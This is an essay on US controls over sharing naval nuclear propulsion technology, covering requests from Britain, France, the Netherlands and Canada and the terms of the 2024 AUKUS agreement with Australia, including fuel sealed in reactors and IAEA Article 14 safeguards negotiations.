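1. The partner's engineers redesign the core to last longer. They keep the supplier's fuel material, the gaps between the fuel elements and the temperature limits, because they know that these work. Anyone who holds the new drawings can read those figures.
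2. The engineers then design another core with new dimensions. Fewer of the supplier's figures remain, but the engineers may still rely on the supplier's tests to show that a part is safe.
3. A third country asks to buy this later reactor. It needs the drawings to build it, the safety case to judge it and the manuals to run it. The partner cannot provide these without also passing on what is left of the supplier's information, so it needs consent for the sale.

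The Trafalgar class, which Britain offered to Canada, was roughly at the third step, with a British core in an S5W-family plant.

Some features were easy to assign to one country, such as the British raft that quietened the machinery. Zirconium fuel was harder to assign, because the British had rejected it until American information changed their minds. Once engineers have seen someone else's solution, it is hard to prove whether they would have found it alone. The records that might have settled such questions were secret, and each government had an interest in defending its own account. Britain also depended on the United States for enriched uranium and submarine missiles, so it had good reason to ask for American consent before a sale rather than argue about it afterwards.

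### France asks for a reactor and gets fuel

France had wanted a submarine reactor since December 1957, when Dulles offered NATO members help with nuclear propulsion. On 5 July 1958, three days after Congress's amendment became law, Dulles told General de Gaulle in Paris that the United States intended to help with French submarines if France wished, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958). De Gaulle took this as a commitment.

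By the following spring, American officials had split the request into enriched uranium, which involved no secrets, and a complete reactor, which did. A White House paper dated 19 March (White House, 1959) described security as a major obstacle. The French had agreed to run the project through their defence ministry, which the Americans had cleared, instead of their atomic energy commission. The paper judged that the reactor could go forward within two weeks, but identified two main hazards. Senator Anderson of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was opposed, and Rickover had encouraged him by arguing that the submarine was America's "last major secret". France was also withdrawing its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, which would add to the committee's distrust.

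The Atomic Energy Commission was a third obstacle. In April its chairman, John McCone, told Christian Herter, who was succeeding Dulles as Secretary of State, that most of his fellow commissioners opposed any secret reactor agreement with France, even though security at the French defence ministry seemed adequate. They would probably accept an agreement limited to fuel. Farley (1959), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded that Herter and McCone settled for a fuel agreement. A State Department colleague of Herter's said he had been telling the French that bureaucratic, legal and security problems were causing the delay, though he was sure they understood that the fleet was part of the reason.

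The law did not require this refusal. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Herter complained that the United States could share secrets only with countries that had already developed a nuclear capability. This was broadly true of weapons, but the 1958 provisions on military reactors had no such condition.

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 7 May 1959 the United States and France signed an agreement for the sale, over ten years, of enriched uranium for a French land-based prototype reactor.

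Even with this limited help, France could not test the new submarine fuel elements under radiation at home. Its only suitable facility was covered by an earlier agreement with the United States on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which barred any military use. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, a French official, Perrin, asked McCone whether the tests could take place in the United States.

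In October 1962, the *New York Times* reported that Washington planned to keep Eisenhower's promise by selling France a complete Nautilus-type submarine, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Sub for France*. TIME gave the price as $63 million and noted that Congress might still stop the sale. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, objected to sending secrets to countries with unstable politics and doubtful security. According to the description of a folder in the JFK Library's *NATO* papers, American officials also considered selling France a Skipjack, the class whose plant Britain had bought. Neither sale took place. De Gaulle's rejection of President Kennedy's nuclear plans for NATO in January 1963 probably made a sale less likely.

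### Submarines for a NATO force

Kennedy's plans included a fleet that several NATO countries would own and man together. Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor advising the State Department, had proposed it in 1960. He wanted to give the European allies a nuclear deterrent that no single country could seize, so the force would use Polaris missile submarines with crews of mixed nationality. According to Duncan, Eisenhower was enthusiastic and compared the force to the French Foreign Legion. Kennedy was more cautious, but the idea revived after he agreed in December 1962 to sell Polaris missiles to Britain. American officials then wanted at least three nationalities aboard each submarine, so that none could dominate.

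This would have meant teaching foreign sailors to run current American reactors. Admiral George Anderson, the navy's professional head, shared the senator's doubts. He pointed out that American crews trained on prototypes that the Commission also used for secret research, and he thought the Commission was unlikely to let foreigners in.

Rickover thought that mixed crews were unsafe. On 17 January 1963 he told the admiral that if the government insisted on them, the captain and everyone who ran the reactor should come from the same country. He also promised to help if the decision went against him. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, advised Kennedy to hear Rickover's views and enlist his support. Before Rickover met Kennedy on 11 February, he warned close colleagues that he might come back without a job. In the meeting, which lasted about half an hour, he told Kennedy that differences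 of language and background would make accidents more likely, though mixed crews could be made to work if necessary. His main objection was that nobody could keep the information secret once a mixed-crew force had it.

Kennedy gave no sign of his opinion. Within days Rickover heard that the President had told the National Security Council he was persuaded and that any force should use surface ships. Kennedy had also mentioned the difficulty of getting Congress to approve submarines. McCone, by then head of the Central Intelligence Agency, argued that officials had exaggerated both the risks and the committee's opposition. Kennedy ordered another study, after which McCone agreed to keep the decision.

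The Italians and Germans still preferred submarines. In March an American negotiator proposed to Rickover that the force start with surface ships and get submarines later. Theodore Rockwell, who followed international matters for Naval Reactors, replied that they could find out who really wanted the force by ruling out submarines for good and seeing who still joined.

The navy tried a mixed crew on a steam-powered destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts, in 1964 and 1965. Half the crew was American and the rest came from five other countries. The ship did well in exercises, but sailors sometimes had to push aside a colleague who could not explain himself quickly enough in English. This language problem supports Rickover's point about safety, though a destroyer's crew is only loosely comparable to specialists trained together on a reactor. Political support for the force faded, and no nuclear ship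 ever had a mixed crew.

### Italy and the Netherlands

Italy and the Netherlands also asked the United States for submarine technology. In a June 1969 letter, Holifield told the Secretary of State that the United States had rejected numerous requests from both countries, but he gave no details of the Italian ones. Only Britain had received technology, because of its special relationship with the United States over the atomic bomb, while France had received fuel.

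He wrote because he thought President Nixon was about to make an exception for the Dutch. On 26 May the Atomic Energy Commission had told the Joint Committee that the agencies concerned recommended turning the Dutch down. Days later, Nixon and the Dutch prime minister agreed to study closer cooperation on nuclear propulsion. Sonnenfeldt (1969), in *Troubles over the Dutch Nuclear Propulsion Issue*, complained to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the Commission had revealed an internal recommendation before the President approved it. Holifield could now fairly claim the administration had misled him.

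Holifield's main argument was that Polaris worked as a deterrent only if the Soviet navy could not find the submarines. He feared that even minor technical leaks might help the Soviets find them. To help the Dutch, American engineers would have to explain design, production, testing, training and operation in detail. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency had told the committee in February to assume that anything given to NATO would reach the Soviets. Holifield hoped this was too pessimistic about some allies, but he expected other allies to ask for whatever the Dutch received.

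The committee was unanimously opposed, and it understood that the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were too. By August, the State Department was telling Sonnenfeldt that the Navy was "dragging its feet" on the study Nixon had promised. Sonnenfeldt advised that Nixon or Kissinger would have to win over the committee's leading members in person. These papers do not mention Rickover, and by then the committee had been making much the same case for a decade. The Netherlands never acquired a nuclear submarine.

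### Canada and the Trafalgar class

The Canadian government published a defence White Paper on 5 June 1987, according to the Library of Parliament's *Canadian Defence Policy* (1988). The White Paper proposed buying ten to twelve nuclear attack submarines, mainly to defend the Arctic and patrol the Northwest Passage, which Canada claimed as its own waters. The fullest account of what followed is Brubaker's *Taking a Dive for a Friend* (1990). Brubaker represented the Office of the Secretary of Defense throughout, so he knew the arguments well but belonged to one of the departments that opposed the sale. He also misdates the 1958 agreement by a year.

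The US Navy quickly ruled out selling an American submarine, which left Britain and France as possible suppliers. By July, Vickers had proposed the Trafalgar class, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1987), and France offered its Rubis class.

The British government and the Americans treated a sale of the Trafalgar to Canada as subject to American consent, which was required in two stages. In 1987 the United States let Britain give Canada enough information to make an informed choice. Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, said that equipment and materials would need a further step involving Congress (Hansard, 1987). In July 1988 another minister said that this meant amending the 1959 agreement between the United States and Canada (Hansard, 1988). Canada therefore had to negotiate with Washington even though it would be buying from Britain.

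The Defense and Energy departments and the Navy all opposed the sale. According to Brubaker, their reasons were quite different:

- Naval Reactors doubted that Canada could protect the secrets or had the industry to run reactors safely. It feared that an accident aboard a Canadian submarine would turn the public against all nuclear ships, when about 40 per cent of the US Navy's vessels were nuclear, and close foreign ports to them.
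- The Navy disputed Canada's claim to the Northwest Passage and sent submarines through it without asking. It also liked knowing that any unidentified submarine under the Arctic ice must be Soviet.
- The Defense Department worried about precedent. No country had yet used the rule that lets a state without nuclear weapons withdraw submarine fuel from international inspection, and Brazil and Argentina were justifying uninspected nuclear programmes as submarine projects. It also thought Canada should spend the money on conventional forces.

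The State Department mildly favoured the transfer, mainly because it did not want to refuse two close allies. Reagan approved it in April 1988, apparently without a formal decision paper. According to Brubaker, a personal letter from Margaret Thatcher had influenced Reagan. The State Department announced the decision on 27 April.

Officials then had to negotiate the terms. The British argued that the technology had changed greatly in thirty years and openly resented the continuing American controls. The Americans were annoyed that Britain had already signed a memorandum with Canada that seemed to concede points on safety. Brubaker writes that the two sides amended the 1958 agreement, though any such amendment probably never took effect.

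The talks with Canada lasted more than six months, over three long rounds, and Naval Reactors largely dominated them. Its staff spent days describing how the United States trained and certified operators, tested components and regulated suppliers, and pressed Canada to meet the same standards. Few of the Americans expected Canada to accept the resulting draft, but it did. Canada also agreed to keep its fuel under international inspection until the cores were loaded into a submarine.

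Canada nevertheless gave up the plan in the spring of 1989. The government had already halved the number of boats, critics put the cost at billions more than the official estimate, and by February polls showed that 71 per cent of Canadians opposed the purchase. The Senate Armed Services Committee had also set tough conditions for any revised agreement. *Smart AAV Planned*, a U.S. Naval Institute news column from that July, recalled that American approval had once seemed in doubt, but that Reagan had personally assured Prime Minister Brian Mulroney of his support.

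Brubaker concludes that the protectors of American technology had "prevailed", but in a personal note he admits that nobody knows how far the talks influenced Canada's decision. The admission is more convincing, because Canada had accepted the American terms and it dropped the French option too, which suggests that cost and public opinion mattered most. The talks may have contributed by showing Canadian officials how much a nuclear navy costs to run.

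### Did refusing France cost the United States control?

The French offer to Canada is the best evidence against the American policy. France had built its own submarine reactor after the United States refused to sell it one, and Brubaker doesn't mention France needing American consent to sell the Rubis. If France had bought an S5W in 1959, it would probably have had to ask for consent in 1987, as Britain did. By refusing, the United States gave up a future say over French exports and annoyed an ally whose cooperation it wanted.

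France might well have built its own reactor even if the United States had sold it one. In July 1958 de Gaulle told Dulles that France would have atomic bombs whatever its allies thought, and he wanted control over any American weapons on French soil. He was unlikely to accept a submarine fleet that depended on Washington. Britain had bought one American plant and then designed its own, so an American sale would probably have helped France do the same sooner. The United States had already helped by supplying uranium for the French prototype.

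The refusal also kept American designs out of French hands. Soviet spies could therefore look for the S5W in only one foreign country instead of several, and the Dutch and Italians could not cite a French precedent. The refusal left Washington without control over French submarine sales, but this did no harm in Canada's case because Canada bought none. In Brubaker's account, the Rubis became less attractive to Canada as its technical weaknesses became better understood.

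### Naval Reactors, the President and Congress

Naval Reactors could not veto sharing with other countries. Dulles made his offer to NATO without telling the office, and Reagan overruled it on Canada. Rickover's success with Kennedy in 1963 is the clearest case of its influence, because Kennedy gave Rickover's arguments as a reason. But Kennedy also had doubts of his own and expected trouble in Congress.

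Presidents could promise more than they could deliver. Eisenhower's administration offered France a reactor and Kennedy's planned to sell it a submarine, but France got only fuel. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how Nixon secretly reversed the policy of not cooperating with the French nuclear programme. He could not have sold a submarine reactor in secret, because the law required an agreement to go before Congress first.

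The Joint Committee was therefore Rickover's most useful ally, and it also had influence of its own. Anderson had objected to sharing reactor secrets in 1956, well before the French asked. The committee no longer existed when Canada applied, and Reagan, unlike Eisenhower, could have vetoed a congressional resolution against an agreement.

Naval Reactors lost the argument over whether to share, but it still knew more than anyone else in the government about what a safe reactor programme required. American negotiators relied on that knowledge, so the office could make the terms of consent demanding and expensive even after the President told it to help.

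## The controls written into the AUKUS propulsion agreement

Canada gave up its submarine plan before the United States had transferred any reactors, so Australia is the first country since Britain to get American help in acquiring a nuclear submarine fleet. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), which the United States, Britain and Australia signed in Washington on 5 August 2024, sets much stricter terms than Britain accepted in 1958. Britain bought a plant and learned how to design and fuel its own, whereas Australia may buy, run and maintain reactors but may not make fuel for them.

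### An agreement on information came first

The governments first signed a narrower agreement, covering only information, in Canberra on 22 November 2021, two months after announcing AUKUS. It took effect the following February. The *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Agreement* (Biden, 2024) explains that they needed it for an 18-month study of how Australia should acquire its submarines. Australian officials could not sensibly choose a submarine without learning what its reactor would require of them.

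Under the technical annex to this first agreement, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), the director of Naval Reactors controlled all cooperation jointly with the head of the nuclear organisation in Britain's defence ministry and the top civil servant in Australia's. The 1958 agreement had not mentioned his office. All three governments had to approve in advance any company or individual who took part, and each had to tell the others how it was using the information. The annex also protected the resources of each country's naval reactor programme, so the director could refuse work that would take too much of his engineers' time.

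The 2021 agreement could last only until the end of 2025. The new agreement replaced it on 17 January 2025 and now covers everything the governments exchanged under the old one.

The new agreement lets the US Department of Energy, the British Ministry of Defence and the Australian Submarine Agency authorise people and companies. It does not name the director, but Naval Reactors almost certainly does this work for the Energy Department.

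### Fuel in welded power units

The agreement allows, but does not require, Britain and the United States to sell Australia propulsion plants, parts and related equipment on terms acceptable to the seller. A country that sells a plant must also sell its nuclear fuel. The fuel is highly enriched uranium, and it may reach Australia only sealed inside a complete, welded power unit (a finished reactor).

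Commodore Paul Carter, an AUKUS official at the Ministry of Defence, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the Australians would have no access to the fuel in their nuclear submarines and should not need any (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). He said the United States would sell Virginia-class submarines intact. For the later boats, which Australia plans to build in Adelaide, Rolls-Royce would make PWR3 reactors and Britain would deliver each one as a fully built power module.

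Sealing the reactor protects the secret design of the fuel as well as the uranium. To use the uranium in a weapon, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut open a reactor that becomes intensely radioactive once it has run, and separate the uranium chemically. Australia has no nuclear power stations and only one research reactor, so it would probably have to build much of the equipment first. A determined government could still do this, but the work would be slow and hard to hide.

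Other clauses stop Australia from obtaining or making fuel in other ways:

- Australia may use only uranium supplied under the agreement in its submarines, unless all three governments decide otherwise in writing.
- It may not enrich uranium, produce fuel or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion. The governments would have to amend the agreement to lift this ban.
- It may not enrich or reprocess the material it receives, and it needs written consent from both suppliers to alter that material in any other way.
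- No government may use the agreement to share important information about enrichment, reprocessing or making heavy water, which some reactors use to produce plutonium.
- The suppliers may transfer only as much uranium as the planned submarines need, so Australia cannot build up a reserve.
- Australia may store the material only in places that all three governments have approved in advance.

The negotiators included limits on reprocessing and storage that American law does not require in a military agreement, but they left one gap. The ban on enrichment covers only naval propulsion and the material Australia receives, so the agreement would not stop Australia, which exports about $1 billion of uranium a year, from enriching its own uranium for power stations. That would give Australia some of the skills the agreement is meant to keep from it, though inspectors from the International Atomic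 Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the plant.

Australia also has a weak position on price. The agreement bases the uranium's price on the market, but where there is no commercial market, as with highly enriched uranium, Britain and the United States set the price between them. Australia could object when it negotiates the other terms of a sale, but it would have no other supplier.

The table compares these terms with the ones Britain accepted in 1958.

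| | Britain, 1958 | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | The United States promises to authorise one sale | Both suppliers may sell plants but promise none |
| Fuel | Sold for ten years, and Britain may also make its own | Sold only in sealed reactors, and Australia may not make its own for submarines |
| Reprocessing | The United States will share classified information on how to do it | Banned, and the suppliers may not share the information |
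| Damage | Britain covers the American government against claims | Australia covers both suppliers against nuclear claims |
| Ending the agreement | Most of it lasts until both governments agree to end it | Any government may leave on a year's notice, and it expires in 2075 |

The most likely reason for the difference is that Britain already had nuclear weapons and an enrichment plant, so refusing to teach it about fuel would have achieved little. Australia has neither, and all three governments have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it will not acquire nuclear weapons with their help. Australia repeated that it would not seek nuclear weapons in the UK Government's *AUKUS trilateral statement* (2024), issued after the signing.

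### Who pays for waste and accidents

Australia's longest-lasting duty will be to manage and dispose of all the spent fuel and radioactive waste from its submarines. A reactor at the end of its life will still contain enriched uranium and may contain some plutonium, so the rules on storage and reprocessing will matter for many years after the submarine has retired. Australia will need a disposal site, and both suppliers must agree to it before any fuel goes there.

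Australia must also compensate Britain and the United States for losses and claims from nuclear risks, even if the cause is a mistake in the reactor's design or manufacture. But the suppliers cannot collect from Australia what somebody else has already paid them, and Australia is not liable for nuclear risks from a second-hand American submarine's years in the US Navy. Neither supplier guarantees that its information is accurate or that its equipment is suitable.

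Australia did not get the milder terms that Britain obtained in its 2024 amendment. As a result, the companies that design and build Australia's reactors will not have to worry much about what a nuclear accident would cost their own governments. The suppliers say in a separate, non-binding document that they intend to apply the same standards and quality checks as for their own submarines. They have good reason to, because a serious accident aboard an Australian submarine could lead foreign ports to turn away British and American ones.

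The agreement allows for further arrangements to give "appropriate visibility of activities", but does not specify who would see whose activities. The arrangements might let Australia see how the suppliers are managing risks that Australia will have to pay for, or let the suppliers see how Australia is running the reactors.

### Taking it back, and ending the agreement

Britain and the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of all physical items they have supplied if Australia explodes a nuclear device, or if it materially breaches or withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards agreements with the IAEA or its Article 14 arrangement.

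A broader clause applies to all three governments. If one of them terminates the agreement or materially breaches it, each of the others may demand the return or destruction of what it supplied, including information. Australia therefore cannot be sure of keeping its submarines if it leaves. The clause also gives Australia some protection. If the United States gave notice to terminate, it could not use the clause to recall submarines unless it showed that Australia had committed a material breach.

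It is unclear who would decide whether Australia had broken the agreement's controls. The governments must settle disagreements by consulting each other, and the agreement excludes courts and arbitrators. A government considering whether another has breached the agreement is "expected to consult" the others first, but it may then reach its own conclusion. The agreement does not mention a refund for submarines that Australia has paid for and has to return.

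The right of return is strongest for the uranium, the most dangerous item, because a submarine could sail back to America with its fuel aboard. It is weakest for knowledge, because the suppliers could only ask for the documents back, and what the crew and engineers had learned would stay in Australia.

A year is short notice for a programme that will run for decades. A Virginia-class submarine should never need refuelling, so an American withdrawal would not immediately stop a boat that Australia already had. Losing spare parts, updated manuals and technical advice would cause problems much sooner. Australia would still have to meet its obligations on fuel, waste, liability and secrecy for everything it had received, but the suppliers would no longer be bound to help.

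The agreement expires on 31 December 2075. A submarine with a 33-year life that enters service after 2042 would outlast it. The same obligations will continue after expiry, but Australia would need a new agreement for further supplies.

### Who may see what

Under the agreement, a government can share naval nuclear propulsion information only if it is satisfied that doing so will help its own defence without unreasonable risk. It can then decide which kinds of people may see the information and how far it may spread.

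A person needs both an ordinary security clearance, based on a background investigation, and separate approval to see propulsion information. An Australian naval officer cleared for other secrets at the same level would still need the separate approval, and would get it only if the job required it. Much the same rule applied to British sailors and shipyard workers training in America for Dreadnought.

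The agreement also lets the country supplying the information veto individuals' access. Australia decides whether its own people are eligible, but nobody gets access unless the supplying country's authority determines that their access will not endanger its security. The text does not specify whether American officials must review each Australian by name or can approve whole categories. The 2021 agreement allowed provisional clearances when urgent work could not wait for a full one, but the 2024 annex does not.

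Australia would also need written consent before letting British and American employees see each other's secrets, such as when showing an American drawing to a British engineer in an Australian shipyard. People and organisations from any fourth country may receive material only if all three governments agree in writing. The 2021 agreement banned this entirely, so the new rule is slightly looser. It also gives Australia a say, which Britain and the United States did not have to offer.

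Each contract, subcontract and consultancy agreement involving the information must require the firm to follow the agreement's security arrangements, so a small Australian subcontractor that makes one valve has the same obligations as the shipyard. Governments must keep records of the private sites they have approved, and each site must keep a record of who has access.

The computer security rule gives Naval Reactors its clearest power inside the other two countries. In 2021 the governments agreed only that systems holding propulsion information should be as secure as those holding other secrets of the same level. Under the 2024 annex, all systems that process the information must meet the requirements of the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, including systems that hold only controlled unclassified information, such as some maintenance documents. The annex does not specify an edition of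 the program's requirements, so Naval Reactors can probably tighten those requirements without renegotiating the agreement.

If information goes missing, anyone who knows about it must report it promptly. The country where the loss happened must investigate and tell the others what it finds. Security staff from each country may visit the others to see how their security systems work in practice. But the agreement sets no fines and has no outside inspectorate. If Australian security proved poor, the United States would usually respond by sharing less until it improved.

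### An American pump in a British reactor

Many parts of the later Australian submarines will have both American and British origins. Carter told the International Agreements Committee that American technology was going into the British design and that AUKUS could not supply submarines without the 1958 agreement. The following hypothetical example shows how the rules would apply.

Suppose the United States gives Britain the design of a quiet coolant pump under the 1958 agreement. Rolls-Royce makes the pump for a PWR3 reactor plant, and Britain sells the plant to Australia. Britain would probably be the supplier with rights over the pump as a piece of machinery, because Britain sold it and only the design was transferred under the 1958 agreement.

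Under the AUKUS agreement, the state that supplies an item is normally its Originating Party and keeps rights over it. But if Britain and the United States first exchanged the item under the 1958 agreement, the Originating Party is whichever of them supplied it then. The United States is therefore the Originating Party for the pump's design, even if no American deals with the Australian shipyard.

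Before the sale, Washington must find that letting Australia have the design will promote American defence and will not be an unreasonable risk. Afterwards, it can ask Australia to report who has received the design and can restrict who sees it. It can enforce these limits even if Australia receives only a finished pump and no drawings, because the rules on information also cover information contained in equipment and anything derived from that information. The AUKUS agreement is therefore clearer than the 1958 one about how far American rights extend into a British design, although engineers could still argue over whether a particular part was derived from American work.

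If an engineer at an Australian company studies the American design and invents a better bearing for the pump, Australia must obtain the rights from the company and assign them to the United States, which will own them worldwide. Australia keeps a free, permanent licence to use the bearing for government purposes and for the three countries' mutual defence. The United States must give Britain a similar licence. None of the governments can claim payment from the others.

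The company could make the bearing for Australian submarines if its government gave it a sublicence, but it would apparently need American permission to sell the bearing for a civil pump. It could not freely patent or publish the invention, because patents and publications that use classified or controlled information must go through agreed procedures. The United States would own the bearing, but the invention clause would not let it stop Australia from using the bearing.

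These terms are tougher than earlier ones. In 1958 Britain had to assign only the American rights to such an invention. The 2021 agreement also limited the assignment to rights in the country that had supplied the information.

The rights also depend on who makes the invention and whose work they used. If a Rolls-Royce engineer had invented the same bearing from a design Britain received under the 1958 agreement, that agreement's patent rules would apply between Britain and the United States. If the Australian engineer had worked only from changes that Rolls-Royce had made to the pump, Britain would probably be the Originating Party and would get the rights. If the engineer had used both American and British work, the governments would have to negotiate, because the AUKUS agreement has no rule for dividing ownership.

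### What the suppliers promised without binding themselves

The main agreement mostly sets out what Britain and the United States may share. A separate understanding, signed the same day, gave Australia some assurance that they would. Under it, the two suppliers "should not unreasonably withhold" information, material or equipment. They should also make their best efforts to transfer material and equipment once they have agreed to do so, and all three governments should take reasonable steps to avoid delay.

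The understanding is not legally binding, and a government can withdraw with a year's notice. Under a large exception, cooperation must not reduce Britain's or America's ability to meet its own military needs, or degrade either country's naval reactor programme.

If Australia asked for data on a worn reactor part, Naval Reactors might reply that the relevant engineers were busy with a fault in American submarines. Australia could argue that the delay was unreasonable, and the Americans could answer that the understanding protects their own fleet. Australia could raise the matter with ministers, but it would have no legal claim and no tribunal to hear one.

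Rickover could have used much the same argument to refuse British requests after 1963, when he was short of staff. But Britain had no written promise of reasonable treatment for later reactor designs. The promise to Australia should make an outright refusal more embarrassing, and Australia's plans depend so heavily on American help that a long refusal would damage the whole partnership. The American office would still judge how much help it could spare.

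### The Article 14 arrangement

Australia also has to satisfy the IAEA. As a country without nuclear weapons, it has a safeguards agreement under which the agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The inspectors normally compare a country's records with the material they find and measure samples. Powering a submarine is a military use of nuclear material, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it. Article 14 of the safeguards agreement therefore lets a country remove nuclear material from ordinary safeguards while a submarine is using it, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

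No country has ever completed such an arrangement.

Under the AUKUS agreement, Britain and the United States may not transfer any nuclear material to Australia until Australia's safeguards arrangement with the agency is in place. Both suppliers must also agree with Australia that the proposed terms are good enough, so either could block a draft that Australia and the agency were ready to accept. They can object if the draft would reveal too much about the reactor, interfere unduly with the submarines or fall short of the "highest nonproliferation standard". If the agency later stopped applying the safeguards, the three governments would have to set up equivalent checks immediately.

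The governments have promised to keep propulsion information from the IAEA. They must also ensure that Australia can give the agency the other information and access it needs. These duties are hard to combine because an inspector who measured the radiation around a reactor might learn something about its core, and a submarine on patrol cannot report where it is. Carter said in October 2024 that officials were still working out with the agency how to apply safeguards to a sealed power module.

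The simplest method would be to treat the reactor as one item. Inspectors would identify it when it arrived, check periodically that it was still there and unopened, and account for it again when it left the submarine. They would not need to see the fuel, but they would have to rely on the suppliers for the amount of uranium inside, since the reactor would come from a British or American factory. This reliance is a limited problem because Australia could not have taken uranium out of an unopened reactor, whatever the original amount. Checks would be harder during a long patrol, because inspectors would have to wait for the submarine to return.

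The inspectors also need to look for secret activity elsewhere, because a country planning a weapon would have little use for a sealed reactor without somewhere to process the fuel. The three governments have said that the agency should be able to confirm, throughout the submarine programme, that Australia has not diverted material, misused its nuclear facilities or hidden any nuclear activity.

### The fear of a precedent

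In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official and one of the plan's main critics, calls Article 14 a loophole. He argues that once uranium leaves routine safeguards, inspectors lose continuous knowledge of where it is, and a country could divert it. He is particularly worried about highly enriched uranium, because a country could use it in a weapon without enriching it further. He also thinks exempting submarine fuel creates a two-tier system, in which some countries without nuclear weapons can keep material that others must leave under full inspection.

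Rauf is also concerned that more countries will follow Australia. Brazil already had a submarine programme. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), Rauf added South Korea and warned that the three programmes would involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade.

China has repeatedly raised the AUKUS plan at the IAEA's Board of Governors. Britain replied for the three AUKUS governments in September 2026. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and comply with safeguards. The three governments accused China of using the issue for political purposes. They also argued that countries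 are entitled to negotiate with the agency in confidence, and promised that the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action".

The governments have the better legal argument. Article 14 allows for military uses other than weapons, and Rauf concedes that the rule exists when he calls it a loophole. He has a stronger case that the rule is bad, because it was written for an untested situation and the first arrangement will influence what later applicants expect.

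South Korea could cite Australia's use of Article 14 without accepting the controls that make Australia a relatively safe case. The ban on making fuel and the requirement for a welded unit come from the AUKUS agreement, and Article 14 does not require either. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear submarines in November 2025. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, South Korea wants to design and build the reactors itself and make their fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. This uranium is much less useful for weapons than the material in Australia's reactors, but South Korea would handle it in its own factories, whereas Australia would receive its uranium in a sealed reactor.

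It is hard to know how much AUKUS encouraged South Korea, which may have wanted submarines anyway. But if Australia accepted frequent checks and gave inspectors good access, the agency could use that precedent to ask the next country for at least as much. A weak arrangement would make that harder.

### Negotiations in late 2026

Australia and the International Atomic Energy Agency have been discussing the arrangement for years. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had issued four reports on the Australian programme by the end of 2025, and technical talks were continuing in March 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Any Other Business (AUKUS Partners’ Trilateral Update)* (2026). In a later update, the Mission reported that the two sides were also discussing how to organise safeguards at the new submarine facilities, including the boundaries of the area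 in which inspectors will account for nuclear material. The agency was already carrying out checks related to the programme under Australia's existing safeguards agreements.

In November 2026 Australia and Brazil were still negotiating with the agency, and South Korea had held its first technical meeting with it on 8 October. A South Korean official said an agreement with the agency was effectively a precondition for obtaining fuel, because the United States would not supply a country whose talks were going badly.

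At the Board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador, Li Song, argued that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported that the United States disagreed, saying the agency already had the authority to negotiate Article 14 arrangements. Both sides expect a finished text to reach the Board, but they disagree over who should shape it. The phrase "appropriate action" does not specify whether the Board must approve the text or can just take note of it.

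The United States plans to sell Australia its first Virginia-class submarine in the early 2030s, but it cannot transfer the reactor fuel until the arrangement is complete. China cannot veto the arrangement by itself, but a long dispute at the Board could delay delivery.

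## Preparing Australia to own and run reactors it did not design

Unlike Britain, which already had reactor designers when it bought an American reactor plant, Australia had neither nuclear submarines nor nuclear power stations. It must train crews, teach shipyard workers and set up a regulator before it can take over an American submarine. Vice Admiral Jonathan Mead, who heads the Australian Submarine Agency, told the Australian Senate in October 2026 that the United States would transfer submarines in the 2030s "once we are sovereign-ready", according to Head Topics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*. The United States has a strong influence over what counts as "ready" because it does much of the teaching and can refuse to deliver the submarines.

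### The 2023 plan and how it changed

The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) sets out the March 2023 plan for introducing Australia to nuclear submarines in stages. American submarines began visiting more often in 2023, and Australian sailors joined their crews. From 2027, up to four American submarines and one British one will take turns operating from HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth. The governments call this Submarine Rotational Force-West, and its boats will stay under American and British command. In October 2026 they named USS Colorado as the first American boat in the force. It should return to Stirling to join the force at the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Cavano*, which summarises a report by Breaking Defense.

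In the next stage, Australia would become the first country to buy a complete nuclear submarine from the United States. Under the original plan, it would buy two used Virginia-class boats, in US fiscal years 2032 and 2035, and a new one in 2038. It could buy up to two more if the last stage ran late.

In that last stage, Britain and Australia will each build SSN-AUKUS, the British-designed class with Rolls-Royce reactors. Britain should receive its first boat in the late 2030s and Australia in the early 2040s. By the mid-2050s Australia would have eight nuclear submarines, three to five of them American. The two countries signed a fifty-year treaty on the programme in Geelong, Australia, in July 2025.

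In May 2026, the three defence ministers welcomed a proposal for Australia to buy three used boats instead of a mix of used and new ones, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. All three would be Block IV boats, whereas the new boat would reportedly have been a Block V or Block VII, according to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS revised timeline comparison*.

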